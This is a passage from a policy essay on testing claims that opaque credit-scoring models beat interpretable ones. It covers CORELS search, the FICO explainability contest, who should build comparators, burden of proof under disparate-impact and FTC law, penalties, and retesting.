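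Lower values take longer. Angelino and colleagues timed CORELS on records of about 30,000 people whom New York police had stopped and then frisked or searched, where the task was to predict who had a weapon:

| *λ* | Rules in the best list | Average time to find it | Average time to finish the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
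| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

Most of the time went into the proof, so an auditor who only wants a rival that beats the developer's scorecard can stop as soon as the program finds one.

### Trees, points scores and near-optimal models

The same approach extends to decision trees. Rudin gives a general objective whose penalty can depend on the number of leaves, the end points where a tree makes its predictions. There are far more trees than rule lists of the same depth, so the search is harder. Claims to have optimised a tree also need checking. Rudin notes that one company's optimisation software reportedly often produced trees no better than those from CART, an algorithm from 1984.

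For points scores, the objective is usually the logistic loss, which is largest for confident wrong predictions, plus a penalty that depends on the number of variables used. A common shortcut is to fit a logistic regression and round its coefficients to whole numbers, but Rudin warns that this tends to produce inaccurate scores. If three variables have coefficients of 0.4 and a fourth has 1.4, rounding gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which drops three of the four variables. A developer who takes this shortcut can accidentally build a weak baseline.

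A search can also list every tree that is nearly optimal. If the best objective is 0.34 and the tolerance is 0.01, the program keeps every tree that scores 0.35 or lower and skips a group of trees only when none of them could score that low. This takes longer because the program can skip fewer groups, but it gives users a choice of models. A lender could reject a tree that relies on postcodes and pick another that is almost as accurate. If the search returned only the best tree, the lender might wrongly conclude that no acceptable interpretable model exists.

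### The FICO challenge

In an open competition, the host publishes training cases, keeps the test outcomes hidden and scores entrants' predictions. This can attract more skilled people than an auditor could hire, and it rewards them for making any method predict as well as it can, as the Netflix Prize did for matrix factorisation.

FICO's 2018 contest came close to testing a performance condition. According to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), the data covered 10,459 applications for credit secured on a home, each with 23 input variables. Entrants had to predict whether the borrower would fall more than 90 days behind on payments within two years, and to explain their models.

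A team from IBM won with two rules of three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that these rules were right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. A team led from Duke University, which included Rudin, won a separate award for a model that adds up points from groups of related variables. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) explains that the model gives each variable points in steps, so the risk can rise quickly over one range and slowly over another. A plain regression would miss such patterns, so the Duke model is a stronger comparator.

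Rudin, who entered the contest, concluded that opaque models had no advantage on these data. The organiser, FICO, said in its announcement of the winners that they had shown that complex algorithms can also be explainable, but two short rules are not a complex algorithm. A separate FICO article, *Explainable AI and the FICO Score*, is closer to Rudin's view and says that highly predictive models need not be opaque, at least in credit scoring. The summary of We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, an article about the contest, says that one team broke the rules by submitting an interpretable model. IBM's winning model was also interpretable, so at least two teams submitted one.

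The contest cannot settle the argument because the first prize did not depend on accuracy alone. According to Arya and colleagues, FICO showed data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out what the model had predicted. Accuracy counted for 70% of their score and speed for 30%, which gave two short rules an advantage. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) also objects to FICO's description of one task as using the explanations to predict the test cases, because an algorithm could do well at this by making accurate predictions that nobody could interpret.

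The two-point gap between IBM's rules and the best model is also hard to interpret, because Arya and colleagues do not say whether the best model was opaque. The Duke team's original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), states that most algorithms, including those that produce interpretable models, perform almost equally well on data of this kind. IBM's rules may therefore have been less accurate than the best interpretable model. To test a performance condition, a host would have to admit only interpretable models and rank them by accuracy on hidden cases.

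### Cost, privacy and the hidden test set

| Approach | Main cost | Who gets the data | Risk of overfitting the hidden test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Fees for the model and some computing time | The auditor, and possibly the model's provider | Low if the auditor picks one model before testing |
| Certified search | Expert preparation of the variables | The auditor | Low if the auditor picks one model before testing |
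| Open competition | Prizes and staff to run it | All entrants, unless the host runs their code | High if entrants can see many test scores |

Certified search is the easiest to keep private. Most of the experiments by Angelino and colleagues would run on a laptop, so the lender's records need not leave the auditor's office. In the study by Ellington and colleagues, the only outside connection was to the language model's provider, but any data given to the model went through that connection. An auditor could reduce this exposure by showing the model only the variable names and running its script on the records locally. The auditor would also have to stop the script from printing customers' details in messages sent back to the model.

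A competition exposes the data most. Quartz reported that FICO gave entrants real, anonymised credit applications. Removing names may not protect applicants, because somebody who already has a person's credit history could match it to the published record. The host can avoid this by running entrants' code on its own computers, but entrants who can't see the data would find it harder to spot errors or invent useful variables.

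A large competition can also make the interpretable rival look better than it is. Suppose 1,000 entrants submit equally accurate models, the host tests them on 2,500 hidden cases, and for any two models, exactly one is right on 10% of the cases. On average, luck would put the winner's score about 1.4 percentage points above its true accuracy. If the opaque model had a real lead of 2 points, it would appear to lead by only about 0.6. To prevent this, the host can choose the winner on one hidden set and compare it with the opaque model on another, for which no entrant has seen any scores.

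An auditor who collects several attempts from a language model faces a smaller version of this problem, and can use validation data to choose among them. When Ellington and colleagues did this, the chosen attempts had a mean strength of 0.92, compared with 0.93 for the attempts that did best on the test data.

Even a well-hidden test set can leak outcomes. Ellington and colleagues dropped a task from one experiment because the number of times each row appeared in the test file revealed the outcome. Someone competing for a prize would probably have noticed this and used it to make predictions.

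An auditor can also combine the approaches. CORELS cannot create useful new variables, such as the share of a credit limit that an applicant has used, but the auditor can get ideas for them from a language model or a competitor. Adding the best ones to the inputs and running a certified search would then show how well the best rule list using those inputs could do on the training data.

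## Who should choose the comparator, and what a false claim should cost

An outsider can expose a weak baseline by building a better one, but only if somebody appoints the outsider, pays for the work and provides the data. A regulator that adopts a performance condition can let the developer choose the comparator, name a standard one itself, hire someone independent to build one, or wait for critics to come forward. It must also decide who loses when the test is inconclusive and what happens to a developer whose claim proves false.

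### Four ways to assign the job

| Who provides the comparator | Who pays | Who has the knowledge | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, who must justify the choice | The developer | The developer knows the data but may know little about interpretable models | The developer does poor work on the comparator |
| The regulator, which names a standard | The regulator for drafting it, the developer for running it | The regulator sees many firms' models but knows less about each firm's data | Industry lobbies for an easy standard, or the developer runs it badly |
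| An independent builder | The developer, through a fee, or the public | The builder knows the methods but has to learn the data | The builder goes easy on the developer to win more work |
| Anyone who challenges the claim later | The challenger | Competitors, academics and campaigners, few of whom have the data | The developer withholds data, or competitors make groundless challenges |

Asking the developer to justify its choice of comparator does not help much if the developer is sincere but unskilled. Rudin notes that many organisations have no analysts trained to build interpretable models. Such a firm could honestly report that it had tried its best.

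A standard comparator works well when many firms sell models for the same task. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial recognition software from many developers. One developer, IntelliVision, advertised one of the highest accuracy rates in the world. Ferguson (2024) pointed out in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that its software was not among the top hundred in NIST's tests. IntelliVision could not weaken its rivals' models in those tests because NIST ran them.

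A lender's records are private, so a regulator could name only a method, such as a points score with up to 20 variables. The lender would still prepare the data and fit the score, and could do both badly. The European health assessors described earlier have a similar problem, because they can name a comparator but cannot order a trial. Regulators may also lack the expertise. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect financial authorities to need more training, because even inherently interpretable models can be hard to understand.

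An independent builder's incentives depend largely on who hires it. Rudin compares the sellers of opaque models with the credit rating agencies that assessed mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies that profit are not necessarily responsible for errors. A builder chosen and paid by the developer would similarly collect its fee even if its scorecard was poor, and would lose nothing if the regulator then approved an unnecessary opaque model.

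The regulator could instead assign builders at random, charge the developer, and pay each builder a bonus for a strong baseline. A bonus alone might not be enough, because the developer could promise the builder future contracts in return for a weak baseline. In the earlier illustration, a weak baseline was worth 6 million to the developer, so those contracts could be worth more than any plausible bonus. Hiring two builders who don't know about each other would make such a deal harder.

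Later challenges cost the regulator little at first and attract people with a strong motive, such as a company that sells a competing scorecard. But the opaque model stays in use until a challenge succeeds, and nobody may bother to challenge a little-known model. Challengers also need data, and the regulator could protect the lender's records and the test cases as it would in an open competition. A refundable deposit would discourage groundless challenges.

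The regulator can combine these arrangements. The developer could submit its own baseline with the data and logs, an independent builder could try to beat that baseline when the stakes are high, and outsiders could challenge the result later.

### The burden of proof

In the auditor's earlier test, the opaque model led by 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 3.96. The same result and the same one-point margin can lead to opposite decisions, depending on who must prove their case. If the developer must show a lead of more than one point, the model fails, because the interval includes smaller leads. If the rule bans the model only when somebody shows that an interpretable rival is within one point, the model stays in use, because the interval also includes larger leads.

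The default outcome applies whenever the interval contains the margin. If the two models continue to disagree on about 10% of cases, the effect of the test set's size is:

| Fresh cases | Observed leads at which the default applies | Chance that the evidence overturns a wrong default |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.0 to 3.0 points | 17% |
| 4,000 | 0.0 to 2.0 points | 52% |
| 16,000 | 0.5 to 1.5 points | 98% |

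The last column gives the chance that a model with a true lead of 2 points passes when the developer has the burden of proof. It also gives the chance that a challenger who has the burden wins a ban on a model with no true lead.

A small test set therefore favours whoever benefits from the default. A developer that must prove superiority wants more test cases, whereas one whose claim stands until someone disproves it has a reason to release as few as possible. Since the developer usually holds the data, this is a good argument for giving it the burden of proof. But with only 1,000 cases, a model with a real lead of 2 points would fail to prove it 83% of the time. The regulator could reduce this problem by asking for more cases after an inconclusive result instead of rejecting the claim for good.

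### Less discriminatory alternatives

The burden of proof is also disputed in American discrimination law. The theory of disparate impact covers practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, even if nobody intended this, and a case can depend on who must find a less discriminatory alternative.

According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, a worker in an employment case must first identify a practice that causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. These steps are part of Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so a federal agency cannot repeal them.

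Federal agencies have nevertheless made such cases harder to win. In a June opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) argued that employers need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that plaintiffs must provide evidence of an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. In September 2025, according to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) ordered its pending charges closed if they relied solely on disparate impact, generally with a notice that the worker could sue. DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* adds that the agency has since stopped prioritising these claims, although it accepts that they remain part of Title VII. Workers can still go to court, but they have less help finding an alternative.

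The change in lending law is larger. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* quotes the old federal commentary, which required a practice with a disparate impact to serve a legitimate purpose that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by means with a less disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed this test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026. A claim under the regulation now requires proof of intentional discrimination, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

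The rule's future is uncertain. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October. This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under that act in 2015.

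New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction. Under its rules since December 2025, a worker must show that a less discriminatory alternative exists, but in housing and mortgage lending the lender must prove that none does, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *New Jersey Adopts Disparate Impact Rules Under LAD* (2025). The state put the burden on lenders partly because borrowers have little insight into lenders' standards and automated tools. Mayer Brown's *Attention Lenders* (2026) objects that this requires lenders to prove a negative. The industry is contesting the rules in federal court, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

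The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Rules Pertaining to Disparate Impact Discrimination* (2025) also dropped the draft's requirement that an alternative be "equally effective". The Division explained that an alternative may cost somewhat more or take somewhat more work. The federal housing department rejected the same phrase in 2013, added it in a 2020 rule that a court blocked, and removed it in 2023.

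A performance condition needs the same choice. In the lender example, the tuned scorecard has an AUC of 0.83 and the network 0.835. The scorecard is not "equally effective" if that means no loss of accuracy. It would probably count as an alternative under wording like New Jersey's, but that wording does not define how large a loss is acceptable. A numerical margin would define this in advance.

### Advertising claims about accuracy

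The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, expects companies to have evidence for a claim when they make it, a duty called substantiation. A claim can be unlawful for lack of support, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that a better rival exists.

Workado, for example, advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, according to the FTC's complaint. The company said it had developed the detector using a wide range of material, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model could effectively classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order requires Workado to have "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about the detector's effectiveness when it makes the claim, to keep that evidence, and to submit four yearly compliance reports.

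The case closest to a claim that a complex model beats a simple one involved Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners. A proposed settlement in 2024 barred Evolv from misrepresenting the scanners' accuracy and false alarm rates, including in comparison with traditional metal detectors. It also required the company to let certain schools cancel their contracts, the FTC announced. The FTC alleged in a separate case that IntelliVision had no evidence for its claim to have one of the highest accuracy rates on the market.

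These cases do not establish how strong a comparator must be. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard of evidence for AI performance claims is still developing, though it will probably require information about testing and training. If a lender's supplier advertised its network as more accurate than any scorecard but had tested it only against an untuned one, the supplier could be charged with making an unsupported claim. It could avoid this by claiming only that the network beat the scorecard it was tested against, which would be true but not very informative.

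The Trump administration has told the FTC not to burden AI innovation unduly. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes the result as less enforcement against AI tools themselves, but continued enforcement against deception. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because the possibility of misuse did not show that Rytr had broken the law. In July 2026, it proposed a policy statement under which wrong answers from an AI system are not necessarily deceptive, but misrepresenting how often they occur may be.

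### What a false claim should cost

Rudin suggests that selling an opaque model could count as false advertising if an equally accurate interpretable one exists. This goes further than requiring sellers to substantiate their claims, because a seller that says nothing about rival models makes no comparison for the FTC to question. To treat the sale itself as deceptive, a court would have to accept that selling an opaque model implies that buyers need one. The FTC seems unlikely to argue this after the Rytr decision.

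The suggestion could also be harsh on honest developers. A company might search thoroughly, find no good interpretable model and start selling a network. Five years later, a student might discover an accurate rule list. The company made no false claim at the start. It would be fairer to hold it liable only if it kept marketing the network as necessary after learning about the rule list.

The penalty should depend on what the developer knew and did. If the developer searched competently but a stronger baseline turns up anyway, the regulator can withdraw approval without a fine. If the developer lacked adequate evidence for its claim, the regulator could also make it return its profits, without having to prove intent. The largest penalties would be for developers whose records show that they hid a stronger baseline.

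Making developers return their profits deters little if most false claims go undetected. By the earlier calculation, the penalty must be about ten times the gain to deter a developer that faces a 10% chance of exposure. Penalties in recent FTC cases were far smaller. DiResta reports that FBA Machine allegedly defrauded customers of more than $15 million with promises of income from AI-powered software. The proposed judgment was $15.7 million, and the FTC suspended part of it because the defendants could not pay. The FTC's listed requirements for Workado did not include a payment. A regulator may therefore deter more false claims by rebuilding more baselines than by raising fines that small firms cannot pay.

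### Cost and delay

Small developers may struggle to pay for an independent comparator. A fee of 50,000 is 0.5% of revenue for a model that earns 10 million, but half of revenue for one that earns 100,000. New Jersey's bankers raised a similar objection to the state's discrimination rules, saying that officials had not considered the effect on small businesses. The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights replied that the rules only codified existing law and so created no new requirements. A regulator introducing a performance condition could not give that reply, because the condition would be a new requirement.

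It could instead match the work to the stakes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that existing guidelines already require financial firms to rate their models by risk. For a low-risk model, a baseline written by a language model in half an hour might be enough, while a model that decides who gets a mortgage would justify having someone independent build the baseline. Rudin argues that, for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time costs less than a flawed or overly complicated model. That argument is stronger for society than for the developer, which pays the analysts but may not pay for the errors.

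Checking the comparator can also delay a useful model. In the lending data that Blattner and colleagues studied, restricting the lender to a very simple model cut the 4.5-point gap in approval rates between majority and minority applicants by only 1 point, far less than suitable conditions on the complex model did. Delay could therefore harm the applicants the regulator wants to protect, although a better simple model might have narrowed the gap further.

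While waiting, a developer can run the opaque model alongside the existing one without using its outputs to make decisions. This would also produce fresh test cases. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance from insurance supervisors that suggests insurers use complex AI in a similar way, only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models. The regulator could also set the builder a deadline of, say, 60 days. The deadline should run from the day the builder receives usable data, because otherwise the developer could win by handing the data over slowly.

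### Disputes over what counts as interpretable

The developer benefits from a narrow definition of interpretability because it excludes strong rivals, while a challenger benefits from a broad one. For example, a challenger might beat a network with a 300-variable regression and call the regression interpretable because anyone can read its formula.

No general definition will settle such disputes. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models in which people can understand how the variables work together to models that are only lightly restricted, for example by requiring predicted risk to rise with a certain input. Official definitions of the related term explainability also differ. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that American regulators ask how a system turns inputs into outputs, while the OECD emphasises whether the people affected can understand the result.

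The regulator can settle the question separately for each use, before anyone builds a model. For consumer loans, it might accept points scores with up to 20 variables and trees with up to 16 leaves. It could also test other candidates by checking whether loan officers, given the model and some applications, can work out its predictions. Either approach would exclude some reasonable models, but the developer and the challenger would know the limits in advance.

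Secrecy needs a separate rule. Rudin writes that COMPAS, according to its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it. If so, the owner could meet a requirement for an interpretable model by publishing COMPAS, without showing that it predicts better than any alternative.

### Expiry dates and retesting

A comparator that was strong when the regulator approved the opaque model may become weak as interpretable methods improve or new data become available. The regulator could therefore let each approval expire after a few years unless the developer wins a new comparison. None of the performance conditions proposed so far appears to include an expiry date, though rules themselves sometimes expire, as New Jersey's discrimination rules do after seven years.

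For the new comparison, the developer should refit the old comparator to recent data and add any stronger interpretable methods developed since the original test. Repeating that test with the original scorecard would show only whether the network still outperforms an outdated model.

Frequent retesting on small samples would remove some good models by chance. If a network has a true lead of 2 points and must show a lead of more than 1 point, it has a 52% chance of passing a test with 4,000 fresh cases. Its chance of passing three such tests in a row is 14%, which rises to 94% if each test has 16,000 cases. A regulator with few cases could wait longer between tests or combine several years of data, though the oldest cases may no longer resemble current applicants.

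If a developer can make unlimited attempts, a network that should fail may eventually pass by luck, as it may when a developer tests on many datasets. The regulator should therefore limit how often a developer can retry after a failure, unless the model has changed substantially.

Lenders have no repayment records for rejected applicants, which also distorts later tests. The network has already rejected most of the applicants it can easily identify as risky, so it may look worse on the rest than a scorecard that wasn't used to select them. The lender can correct for this by approving a small random sample of the applicants the network would reject and giving them extra weight in the test. Some of these loans will lose money, so the regulator and the lender should agree on the sample size when the regulator first approves the network.
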